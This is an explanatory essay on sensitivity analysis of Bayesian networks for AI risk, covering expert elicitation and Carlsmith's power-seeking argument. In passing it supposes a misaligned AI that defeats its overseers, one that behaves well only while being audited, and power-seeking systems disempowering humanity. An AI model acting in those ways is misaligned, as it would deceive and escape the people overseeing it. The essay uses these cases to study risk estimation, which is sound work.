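# Sensitivity analysis of Bayesian networks in AI risk modelling when the probabilities are sparse and disputed

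## What is a Bayesian network, and what does a sensitivity analysis test?

A Bayesian network is a probabilistic model that breaks one hard question into several smaller ones. The modeller lists the uncertain events that bear on an outcome, draws arrows from each event to those it directly influences, and gives each event a probability for every combination of its direct influences. The rules of probability then combine these into a probability for the outcome. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised the method in the 1980s, and people have since applied it to medical diagnosis, fault detection and insurance.

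AI risk modelling is the attempt to estimate how likely AI systems are to cause serious harm, and by what routes. Analysts have only recently started using Bayesian networks for this, and they struggle to find the numbers the networks need. Many of the small probabilities have no record of past cases to draw on, so specialists supply estimates, which can differ by a factor of ten or more. The usual response is sensitivity analysis, in which analysts vary the inputs and record how far the conclusion moves. How much they learn depends on which inputs they vary and why those inputs are uncertain.

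### Nodes, arrows and tables

Each uncertain variable in the network is a node. An arrow from one node (the parent) to another (the child) means that the child's probabilities depend on the parent's state. The arrows may not form a loop. Every node has a conditional probability table with one row for each combination of its parents' states, or a single row if it has no parents. Each entry in the table is called a parameter, and the choice of nodes and arrows is called the structure.

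The tables together fix the joint distribution, meaning the probability of every complete combination of states. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, write the rule as a product over all p variables:

P(Y₁, …, Yₚ) = P(Y₁ given its parents) × … × P(Yₚ given its parents)

Any joint probability distribution can be written as a product in which each variable is conditioned on all the variables before it. A Bayesian network conditions each variable only on its parents. By leaving out an arrow, the modeller therefore claims that the earlier variable adds no information about the child once the parents' states are known.

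### The example network

The example network has four nodes, each either true or false. It is made up for illustration, and none of its numbers are estimates for a real system.

- M: the AI system is misaligned, that is, it pursues aims its developers did not intend.
- O: oversight fails, so the people and tools that should catch harmful behaviour miss it.
- H: serious harm occurs.
- E: an audit of the system produces a warning.

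Arrows run from M to H, from O to H, and from M to E. A parameter's base value is the number it has before the analysis varies it, and its range runs from the lowest to the highest value the analysis allows.

| Parameter | Base value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| P(M) | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.6 |
| P(O) | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| P(H given M and O) | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| P(H given M without O) | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.2 |
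| P(H without M) | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.03 |
| P(E given M) | 0.6 | none |
| P(E without M) | 0.1 | none |

Strictly, the table for H has four rows, but the two rows without misalignment share the value 0.01 because oversight makes a difference in this example only when there is misalignment to catch. The network therefore needs seven numbers, whereas giving each of the sixteen joint states its own probability would take fifteen. The ranges are deliberately wide. The top of the range is twelve times the bottom for P(M) and thirty times for P(H without M). In real models, such ranges mostly come from elicitation, the structured questioning of experts.

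By the product rule, the probability that all four events happen is

P(M) × P(O) × P(H given M and O) × P(E given M) = 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.018.

To get the probability of harm, add up every joint state in which H is true. The audit drops out of the sum, because a warning and no warning together have probability one. (This is why E's parameters have no range. They cannot affect P(H) until somebody sees the audit's result.) Three routes to harm remain:

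- misalignment with failed oversight: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.030
- misalignment with working oversight: 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.007
- no misalignment: 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008

So P(H) = 0.045. Two thirds of that comes from misalignment with failed oversight, although that combination has a probability of only 0.06.

### Updating on evidence

Now suppose the audit does produce a warning. A warning can come from a misaligned system, with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, or from one that is not misaligned, with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The total probability of a warning is 0.20, and the misaligned systems account for 0.12 of it, so

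P(M given E) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6.

The warning triples the probability of misalignment to 0.6, which also raises the probability of harm. A misaligned system causes harm with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185, so P(H given E) = 0.6 × 0.185 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.115. The seven probabilities in the network's tables are unchanged, and the only new input is the warning.

The calculation also works from effects back to causes. If harm has occurred, the probability that the system was misaligned is 0.037 / 0.045, or about 0.82. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls this diagnostic reasoning and proposes it as a way to find which combinations of events could raise a risk to an intolerable level.

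The calculation implicitly assumes that nobody acts on the warning when it raises the probability of harm. To represent a company that tightens its oversight after a bad audit, the example network would need an arrow from E to O, which it lacks. A reader can find that omission by looking at the arrows, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

### Why AI risk modellers use these networks

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, gives two main reasons for using Bayesian networks in AI risk modelling. They make causal structure explicit, and they let a modeller revise an estimate as test results or incidents come in. The paper's example is a cyberattack in several stages, where a later stage can succeed only if an earlier one has. Some simpler models of cyber risk leave out this dependency by treating the stages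 as independent. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents each of its attack scenarios as a Bayesian network, partly to make the assumptions clear and let others extend the models. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) also singles out Bayesian networks as promising for risks that lead to harm by overlapping routes, but calls for more standard ways to build them and set their probabilities.

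*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumptions in such a network as "transparent and auditable". Its illustration, which is similar to the example network, relates misalignment, insufficient testing and adversarial attacks to harmful outcomes.

Another advantage of a network is that it can be built without data on past catastrophes. Writing on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues point out that regression models generally need large historical datasets, whereas a network lets researchers lay out the conditions under which an unprecedented event would occur. This mostly shifts the problem, because somebody still has to put a probability on each condition, and some conditions, such as a system being misaligned and its overseers missing it, are about as poorly observed as the catastrophe.

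The limitations of Bayesian networks are fairly well understood. A standard network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other. A node's table also grows exponentially with the number of parents. The table for H has four rows because H has two true-or-false parents, and with ten it would have 1,024. Modellers keep the tables small by giving nodes only two states, but then a node cannot represent partial success. An explicit probability can also be a bad estimate. Anybody can see the 0.5 in the table for H and object to it, but if H is an event that has never happened, there is no record to settle the objection.

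### What a sensitivity analysis varies

People often use "uncertainty analysis" and "sensitivity analysis" interchangeably, but *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes them. Uncertainty analysis measures how uncertain the prediction is, while sensitivity analysis identifies which uncertain inputs are responsible. If all five parameters in the example network vary across their ranges at once, P(H) can fall below 0.01 and rise above 0.4. A modeller who has only this result does not know whether to study misalignment or oversight next, and has to trace the spread back to particular parameters to find out.

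A sensitivity analysis is useful even when nobody can check the model against outcomes. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues reason that if the final risk barely responds to large changes in a parameter, errors in that parameter may matter less. They also warn that conclusions can shift a great deal across plausible values. Neither result shows whether the network represents the world accurately. The analysis tests how a conclusion depends on its inputs, so even a stable conclusion can be wrong.

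"Sensitivity" also has more than one meaning in the literature on Bayesian networks. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli separate parametric sensitivity, which concerns errors in the tables, from sensitivity to evidence, which concerns what an observation would do to the output. The earlier attempts they found to apply global methods to Bayesian networks (methods that vary many inputs together) all dealt with evidence. In the example network, sensitivity to evidence looks like this, with every parameter at its base value:

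| Node observed | P(H) if true | P(H) if false |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.185 | 0.010 |
| O | 0.108 | 0.018 |
| E | 0.115 | 0.0275 |

Learning whether the system is misaligned would change the estimate most. But misalignment is the hardest of the three to observe, which is why there is an audit.

Parametric sensitivity is a different exercise, even when it gives the same numbers. If the modeller sets P(M) to 0.6, the top of its range, before any audit, P(H) becomes 0.6 × 0.185 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.115, the same figure as after the warning. But after the warning, the modeller has learned something about this system and still holds that 0.2 was the right starting point. In the parametric exercise, the modeller has no new evidence and is working out what would follow if 0.2 had been the wrong starting point. The difference affects the results when the two are combined. If P(M) starts at 0.6 and the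 audit then produces a warning, P(M given E) is 0.9 and P(H given E) is about 0.17.

The result also depends on which parameters the analysis varies. Jackson and colleagues, in the cyber thresholds paper, describe sensitivity analysis as varying the probabilities of root nodes, the nodes without parents. In the example network, that would mean varying only P(M) and P(O). The three harm probabilities would stay at their base values, even though P(H given M and O) has a range from 0.1 to 0.9 and is on the route that contributes most of the risk.

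Sensitivity to the graph's structure is a separate question from sensitivity to its numbers. Someone who thinks a misaligned system would work to defeat its overseers might want an arrow from M to O, and changing the seven existing numbers cannot add one. Touzet and colleagues call the graph itself a strong assumption that is hard to validate fully. They also distinguish estimation error, which comes from limited data and usually shrinks as data accumulate, from approximation error, which comes from the form of the model and remains however much data is collected. Varying the parameters addresses estimation error but mostly does not address approximation error.

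### Sparse and disputed probabilities

A parameter can have a wide range because its estimate is sparse, meaning there is little data behind it, or disputed, meaning informed people give different numbers. The two problems often occur together. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use expert judgment because data on harms directly traceable to AI are scarce. Jackson and colleagues list both missing data and experts' lack of consensus about the severity of theoretical threats among the difficulties facing AI cyber risk models.

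Take P(O) as a case of sparse data. Suppose testers stage ten incidents and oversight fails in three. The best estimate is 0.3, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.65. If they stage a thousand incidents and oversight fails in 300, the interval shrinks to about 0.27 to 0.33. Nobody in this story disagrees with anybody. The range is wide because the testing was cheap, and more testing narrows it. (Whether staged incidents resemble real ones is a further question, and people might well dispute that.)

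P(M) is more likely to be disputed. Suppose one group of researchers puts it at 0.05 and another at 0.6. Both have read the same papers and seen the same test results, but they disagree about how training shapes a system's aims. Neither group believes the midpoint, 0.325. A single probability distribution over the whole range would also hide the disagreement, since it would look much the same whether it came from one unsure person or two confident groups. Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale of risk analyses by the risk researcher Paté-Cornell. An analysis at its most demanding level presents a family of risk curves, and the distance between them shows the spread of expert opinion. The level below merges them into a single curve.

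More evidence does eventually narrow the dispute, but slowly. A warning is six times as probable from a misaligned system as from any other (0.6 against 0.1), so it multiplies the odds of misalignment by six, whatever they were before. After one warning, the first group's probability of misalignment rises from 0.05 to 0.24 and the second's from 0.6 to 0.9, which widens the gap between them from 0.55 to 0.66. After three warnings the groups nearly agree, at about 0.92 and 0.997. This assumes that the three audits have independent errors, which is optimistic for audits of one system by similar methods.

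It also assumes that both groups accept the table for E. An expert who expects a misaligned system to recognise an audit and behave well during it might set both of E's probabilities to 0.1. A warning would then give that expert no information about misalignment, so no number of warnings would close the gap.

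## Where do the probabilities in AI risk models come from, and how are ranges put on them?

Most probabilities in AI risk models are expert judgments, which *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes as best guesses made because evidence is lacking. The modeller must decide how many guesses to ask for, and then how to turn the answers into base values and ranges.

The table for a true-or-false node with k true-or-false parents has 2^k rows, and each row needs a guess, so each new parent doubles the number of guesses. A node with five parents needs 32. Few experts will carefully answer 32 questions about a single node, especially when most of the rows describe combinations that nobody has ever observed.

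### Noisy-OR

Modellers often cut the number of questions with a rule called noisy-OR. It treats each parent as a separate cause which, acting alone, produces the effect with some probability pᵢ. The effect stays away only if every active cause fails to produce it, and the rule assumes that the causes fail independently. So

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all parents that are true.

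Here p₀ is the "leak", the probability that the effect occurs when none of the listed causes is present. A node with k parents needs k numbers plus one for the leak, so a node with ten parents needs 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

Suppose that criminal misuse, an accidental malfunction and the theft of a model would each cause harm on their own with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, and that harm cannot occur without at least one of them. If all three are present, the probability of harm is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.316. The expert supplies only the three probabilities, and the noisy-OR rule is used to calculate all eight rows of the probability table from them.

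However, noisy-OR does not let causes strengthen each other. In the example network, P(H) without misalignment is 0.01 whether or not oversight fails, so failed oversight must enter the rule as a cause with probability zero. With misalignment and working oversight, P(H) is 0.05, which fits a leak of 0.01 and a probability of about 0.04 for misalignment as a cause. The rule then gives P(H given M and O) as 0.05 instead of the table's 0.5, and overall P(H) drops from 0.045 to 0.018. Failed oversight does no harm by itself but removes a barrier to harm, and noisy-OR cannot represent a barrier. The rule fits much better where several unrelated routes lead to the same outcome.

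Noisy-OR also limits what a sensitivity analysis can find. With ten parents, each pᵢ affects 512 of the 1,024 rows in the probability table, and varying it changes all 512 together according to the noisy-OR formula. However wide the range for each pᵢ, the analysis never tests tables in which two causes reinforce each other.

### How modellers question experts

In a Delphi study, each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The organisers send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, the experts revise their answers if they wish, and the cycle repeats for two or three rounds. Anonymity stops experts from deferring to a senior figure, but they may still feel pressure to move towards the group's average, so a narrower spread in the last round can mean that they learned something or only that they conformed.

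The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a modified Delphi procedure. Experts first study the question and answer privately. They then see each other's answers, discuss them with a facilitator and give a final private estimate. The organisers combine the final estimates mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree.

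For P(O), the organisers might ask about 100 incidents in which an AI system misbehaves, and put four questions to each expert:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest number of these incidents that the overseers would miss?
2. Realistically, what is the highest number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

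The protocol asks for the bounds before the best guess because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The fourth question makes sense only for things that someone could in principle count. The protocol drops it for the probability of a single event, such as a catastrophe before 2030, because no later observation could show that the right probability was inside the interval.

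Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried IDEA on one step of a cyberattack, in which criminals create malware with a language model's help. The experts read about a hacking exercise and assumed it was the hardest one the model could solve. Working alone, they had seven and a half minutes to estimate the criminals' chance of success, followed by five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise. Seven experts gave estimates for all five exercises. The baseline chance of success without a model, taken from earlier forecasting work, was 25 per cent. The experts raised it to between 30 and 35 per cent for the models of the time, and to between 40 and 65 per cent for a model that could solve the benchmark's hardest exercises.

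The experts in this pilot diverged widely, even though they all started from the same 25 per cent. One misreading can set the top or bottom of a range in a group this small, and Murray and colleagues discarded two experts' answers after learning that those experts had misread the question.

### How often the truth falls inside an expert's interval

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a way to test experts before relying on them. Alongside the questions of interest, experts answer questions from the same field whose answers the organisers already know. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four ranges, and for a well-calibrated expert the true values should fall in them 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time.

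Over 20 questions, then, a well-calibrated expert should have about 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four bins. Suppose the counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, so that the truth fell outside the expert's 90 per cent interval eight times when it should have done so twice. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. If sᵢ is the observed share in each bin and pᵢ the expected share, the test statistic is

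2 × 20 × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ) = 12.4,

and a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom turns this into a score of about 0.006. A separate score rewards narrow intervals, since anybody can capture the truth with an enormous one. An expert's weight in the final result is the product of the two scores, and an expert whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

Experts who take such tests are usually overconfident. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge et al., 2010) reports tests of epidemiologists and ecologists on quantities from their own fields. Intervals meant to contain the truth 80 per cent of the time did so about 68 per cent of the time. That is a good result for such tests, probably partly because of the four-question format. In an older experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, mostly with students, 98 per cent intervals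 missed the truth about 40 per cent of the time. If an expert's beliefs follow a bell curve, an interval that captures the truth 68 per cent of the time needs to be about 30 per cent wider to capture it 80 per cent of the time.

It is unclear how well this carries over to AI risk. The test questions have to come from neighbouring subjects, such as benchmark scores or software vulnerabilities, because there are no past AI catastrophes to ask about. An expert who predicts benchmark scores well has shown some skill at expressing uncertainty, but that is weak evidence that their probability of misalignment is reliable.

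### From four answers to a distribution

Suppose an expert answers the four questions about P(O) with a low of 0.15, a high of 0.60, a best guess of 0.30 and 60 per cent confidence. Experts choose different confidence levels, so analysts rescale each interval to a common level, here 80 per cent, by multiplying the distances from the best guess to the low and the high by the same factor. For this expert the factor is 80 / 60 = 1.33. The low becomes 0.30 − 0.15 × 1.33 = 0.10, and the high becomes 0.30 + 0.30 × 1.33 = 0.70. The example network therefore gives P(O) a base value of 0.30 and a range of 0.10 to 0.70.

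A one-at-a-time analysis needs only a range for each parameter. An analysis that draws all the parameters at random also needs a measure of how plausible each value in the range is. This is given by a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over the value of a probability. The usual choice is a beta distribution, which is defined between 0 and 1 and has a density proportional to x^(α−1) × (1−x)^(β−1). The shape parameters α and β control where it peaks and how far it spreads.

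A PERT distribution is a beta distribution rescaled to a chosen interval. With a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b, its shape parameters are α = 1 + 4(m − a)/(b − a) and β = 1 + 4(b − m)/(b − a), and its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. For P(O), where a = 0.10, m = 0.30 and b = 0.70, the mean is (0.10 + 1.20 + 0.70)/6 ≈ 0.33.

PERT treats 0.10 and 0.70 as absolute limits. But the expert was only 60 per cent confident in the original interval, and the true value should still fall outside the stretched interval one time in five. An ordinary beta distribution can allow for this, with a tenth of its probability below 0.10 and a tenth above 0.70. A numerical search gives the shape parameters.

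| | PERT | Ordinary beta |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of 0.10 and 0.70 | absolute limits | 10th and 90th percentiles |
| α and β | 2.33 and 3.67 | 1.45 and 2.35 |
| Most likely value | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Standard deviation | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Average P(H), other parameters at base values | 0.048 | 0.052 |

The beta distribution has twice the standard deviation of the PERT distribution, and so four times the variance, although both come from the same four answers. Some global measures rank parameters by the variance they contribute, so the choice of distribution can decide whether oversight looks important. PERT is popular because it needs only three numbers and peaks at the best guess. When an expert admits that the interval may be wrong, the ordinary beta matches their answers better, even though its peak is slightly away from the best guess.

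### One expert's uncertainty and the spread between experts

The fit above describes one person's uncertainty. With several experts, there is also disagreement between them. If the analyst mixes their distributions with equal weights, the total variance is the average of their individual variances plus the variance of their means.

The two groups that disagree about P(M) might have means of 0.05 and 0.6, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.1 respectively. The average variance within the groups would then be 0.005 and the variance between their means 0.076, so disagreement between the groups would account for about 93 per cent of the total variance. Research that halved both standard deviations without bringing the means closer would reduce the total variance by only 5 per cent.

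An analyst who keeps only the mixture cannot recover this split, so it is worth storing each expert's answers separately, even if the analyst later pools them (combines the experts' probabilities into one).

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known example of disputed inputs in AI risk, a chain of probabilities. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The chain concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research or hacking.

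| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
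| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product of the six probabilities is 0.051, or about 5 per cent. As a Bayesian network, the argument has six nodes and unusually few parameters, because the chain stops once a premise is false, so only one row in each table needs an estimate.

Carlsmith called his numbers unstable and tested them with low-end and high-end values for the premises. The product ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. His central estimate also moved between about 1 and 10 per cent, depending on his mood and on which considerations were on his mind. In May 2022, a year after making the report public, he added that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent, which was outside this second range but still well within the first.

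Differences that seem modest on each premise can produce such a spread. If all six probabilities were equal, each would have to be 46 per cent to give a product of 1 per cent, and 86 per cent to give a product of 40 per cent.

The outside reviewers were further apart than that. In *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2021) published comments and probabilities from twelve of them, some added in 2022 and 2023, and later added forecasts from 21 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction. The twelve reviewers' overall estimates ran from below a tenth of one per cent to above one half. These estimates imply that the reviewers disagreed about individual premises. A reviewer whose overall estimate is above one half must put every premise above one half, and so reject Carlsmith's 40 per cent for premises 3 and 5. An overall estimate below a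 tenth of one per cent requires at least one premise below 32 per cent, which is lower than any of Carlsmith's.

Some of the dispute was about the chain of premises itself. People may be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, and if so, each added premise lowers the product. Carlsmith checked for this by compressing the argument into three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent, though he conceded that he was by then used to thinking about the original six. Nate Soares, one of the reviewers, objected that the chain makes catastrophe depend on many things going wrong together, when it might be more natural to ask how many separate things could each cause it. Varying the six probabilities cannot settle that objection. Carlsmith accepted that catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and would have added a percentage point or two to his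 estimate for it.

There is also disagreement about how to summarise the spread. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that means mislead when conditional probabilities are uncertain across orders of magnitude. Bates gives a best estimate of 1.6 per cent for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but puts more weight on the claim that the risk is more likely than not below 3 per cent. If Carlsmith's extremes of 1 per cent and 40 per cent were equally likely to be right, the mean would be about 20 per cent. Neither camp believes that figure, but it is the chance of catastrophe that somebody faces if they have to act before learning which camp is right. The full distribution is worth reporting because it shows how much there is to learn, but I don't think it is a reason to replace the mean with a lower number.

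These estimates are now out of date, premise 1 most of all. In April 2021 no AI system could reliably carry out a long task by itself. By 2026 commercial systems were planning and completing software work that takes skilled people hours, which makes 65 per cent by 2070 look low. Researchers still disagree about when AI will outperform the best humans at the tasks that matter most for power, but 2070 is more than four decades away. Raising premise 1 to 95 per cent brings the product to only 7.5 per cent, and treating it as certain brings it to 7.9 per cent. A faster timeline alone therefore cannot take the product above 10 per cent, so Carlsmith's revised figure implies that he had also changed his mind about something else.

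### The 2026 Delphi study

A more recent elicitation covers a much shorter period. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, which ran from September to November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts. For each risk in which they claimed expertise, from a list of 24, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent harm such as global democratic collapse.

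The experts did this once on the assumption that nobody adds new safeguards and once on the assumption that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These are some of the average probabilities of catastrophic harm:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
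| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had estimates above 10 per cent. With pragmatic efforts, five did, and none had an estimate below 5 per cent. The risks overlap and the experts did not estimate them jointly, so a modeller cannot add the estimates or multiply them as if the risks were independent.

This study's 95 per cent confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, is the wrong range to put on a parameter because it describes how precisely the study measured the panel's average. It would shrink if more experts with the same opinions took part. If about 100 people answered that question, the interval implies a standard deviation between experts of roughly 25 percentage points, which is more than the average. The study reports that experts diverged sharply over how much probability to give to catastrophe, and that they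 disagreed more about risks without a historical record, including misalignment.

The panel may also lean towards concern. Its members are specialists in AI risk, some of them volunteered, and each rated only the risks they work on. Earlier research on long-range forecasting found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The study contrasts its results with forecasting tournaments that produced probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, but those tournaments counted only catastrophes that killed at least about 800 million people. If H in a network means an event that kills more than a million people, neither set of figures fits it, because the Delphi category also includes financial losses and political collapse, while the tournaments exclude disasters that kill between one million and 800 million.

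## How does a conclusion respond when one probability changes?

In a one-at-a-time analysis, an analyst moves one parameter across its range, holds every other parameter at its base value, and recomputes the output. This produces the sensitivity function, a curve that gives the output probability for each value of the parameter. In a Bayesian network the curve is always a straight line or a piece of a hyperbola, so a few runs of the network are enough to draw it exactly.

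### Without evidence: a straight line

Let m stand for P(M) in the example network. In the product rule, M's table supplies exactly one factor for each complete combination of states: m if the system is misaligned and 1 − m if it is not. Every combination therefore contributes a constant times m or a constant times 1 − m. P(H) is a sum of such terms, none of which contains m², so it is a straight line:

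P(H) = 0.185m + 0.01(1 − m) = 0.01 + 0.175m.

This gives a probability of harm of 0.045 at the base value of 0.2, and 0.019 and 0.115 at the ends of the range, 0.05 and 0.6. Raising the probability of misalignment by one percentage point raises the probability of harm by 0.175 of a percentage point, whatever the starting value of m. Two groups who disagree about P(M) can still agree on that slope if they accept the rest of the network.

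The same argument works for the other parameters. If o stands for P(O), the line is P(H) = 0.018 + 0.09o, so even perfect oversight would leave 40 per cent of the original risk.

### Keeping a row's total at one

A true-or-false node has two entries per row, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. If a node has three or more states, the analyst has to decide where the extra probability comes from. The usual rule, proportional covariation, multiplies all the other entries in the row by a common factor. Their ratios stay fixed and the row still sums to one. When an entry moves from its base value θᵢ⁰ to θᵢ, every other entry in the row becomes

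θⱼ = θⱼ⁰ × (1 − θᵢ) / (1 − θᵢ⁰).

*When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2002) gives the example of a row with entries 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first entry rises to 0.8, the other two must sum to 0.2 instead of 0.4, so they halve to 0.15 and 0.05. Both are linear functions of the first entry, so the output remains linear in it too.

Proportional covariation can misrepresent what an expert means. Suppose oversight could work, partly fail or completely fail, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An expert who decides that partial failures often get worse might raise the probability of complete failure to 0.2, lower that of partial failure to 0.1 and leave 0.7 unchanged. The rule would instead take most of the increase from working oversight, lowering its probability to 0.62. The problem doesn't arise in the example network because all its nodes are true or false.

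### With evidence: a curve

Once somebody has seen evidence, the output is a conditional probability, the probability of the outcome and the evidence together divided by the probability of the evidence. Each of these is a sum over combinations of states, so each is linear in the parameter. The sensitivity function is then a ratio of two linear functions:

f(θ) = (c₀ + c₁θ) / (d₀ + d₁θ).

*The YODO algorithm* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2023) credits this result to Castillo, Gutiérrez and Hadi (1997) and Coupé and van der Gaag (2002). The four constants depend on the rest of the network. As the probability increases across its range, the curve only rises, only falls or stays flat, so the highest and lowest outputs are at the two ends of that range.

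The audit in the example network shows how much the curve can bend. Let x be its false-alarm rate, P(E without M). After a warning,

P(M given E) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.8x).

| False-alarm rate x | P(E) | P(M given E) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.128 | 0.94 | −5.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.60 | −2.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.360 | 0.33 | −0.7 |

Lowering x from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the probability of misalignment after a warning from 0.60 to 0.94. An equal reduction of 0.09, from 0.3 to 0.21, raises it only from 0.33 to 0.42. The odds of misalignment after a warning are 0.12 / 0.8x, so the effect of an error in x depends on its proportional size, and a small absolute error is proportionally large when x is close to zero. Small probabilities of evidence can therefore matter most, even though an expert may describe both 0.01 and 0.1 as "unlikely".

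False-alarm rates are also hard to measure. Suppose testers audit twenty systems that they know are not misaligned and get no false alarms. That would happen 82 per cent of the time if the false-alarm rate were 0.01, but also 12 per cent of the time if it were 0.1, so the result does not firmly rule out the higher rate. It may be hard to find even twenty advanced AI systems that everybody agrees are not misaligned.

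Chan and Darwiche found a similar case in a small network about fire alarms. Someone reports that people are leaving a building, but there is no smoke. The network gave a probability of 0.50 that somebody had tampered with the alarm, and the researchers thought it should be at least 0.65. Their software used the sensitivity functions to calculate which changes to a single parameter would raise it that far. Reducing the probability of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047 was enough, as was raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036. No change to any one parameter in the tables for fire, smoke, the alarm or people leaving would have been enough.

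### Sensitivity values

The sensitivity value of a parameter is the absolute slope of its sensitivity function at the base value. For P(H), which involves no evidence, Chan and Darwiche give a formula for the slope that uses only probabilities the network can already compute. Applied to m, it is

P(H and M) / P(M) − P(H without M, jointly) / P(not M) = 0.037 / 0.2 − 0.008 / 0.8 = 0.175,

where the second numerator is the probability that harm occurs and the system is not misaligned. These are the sensitivity values for the whole example network, before and after a warning:

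| Parameter | Base value | Sensitivity value for P(H) | Sensitivity value for P(H given E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(M) | 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.26 |
| P(O) | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| P(H given M and O) | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| P(H given M without O) | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| P(H without M) | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| P(E given M) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.07 |
| P(E without M) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.42 |

In the P(H) column, the figure for each entry in H's table is the probability that its row applies. Most systems in this example are not misaligned, so P(H without M) has by far the largest figure. The warning makes misalignment more likely, which halves that figure and triples those of the other two entries in H's table. The audit's false-alarm rate had no influence before the warning, but now ties for the most influential entry.

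The slope doesn't reflect how far a parameter could plausibly move. P(H) has its steepest slope with respect to P(H without M), but that parameter's range is only 0.001 to 0.03. Multiplying each slope by the width of the parameter's range gives the swing that a tornado diagram plots, and on this measure P(H without M) drops from first place to last.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Probability Assessments in Bayesian Networks* (Laskey, 1993) introduced these slopes as a way to direct experts' attention. In its worked example, the output is the probability that a patient who has been to Asia and is short of breath has tuberculosis. This output is most sensitive to the probability of tuberculosis given a visit to Asia, with a sensitivity value of about 1.6. The table for shortness of breath comes next at 0.088, and lung cancer, bronchitis and smoking are all below 0.05. An expert with limited time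 should therefore work on the estimate for tuberculosis among travellers.

Laskey acknowledged that a slope describes only small changes around the base value. She suggested using slopes to identify potentially influential parameters, then asking experts for ranges on those alone. This saves effort but would be risky in AI risk modelling, where a parameter with a modest slope may have a wide range. In the example, P(H given M and O) has the smallest non-zero sensitivity value for P(H), but experts' estimates of it range from 0.1 to 0.9.

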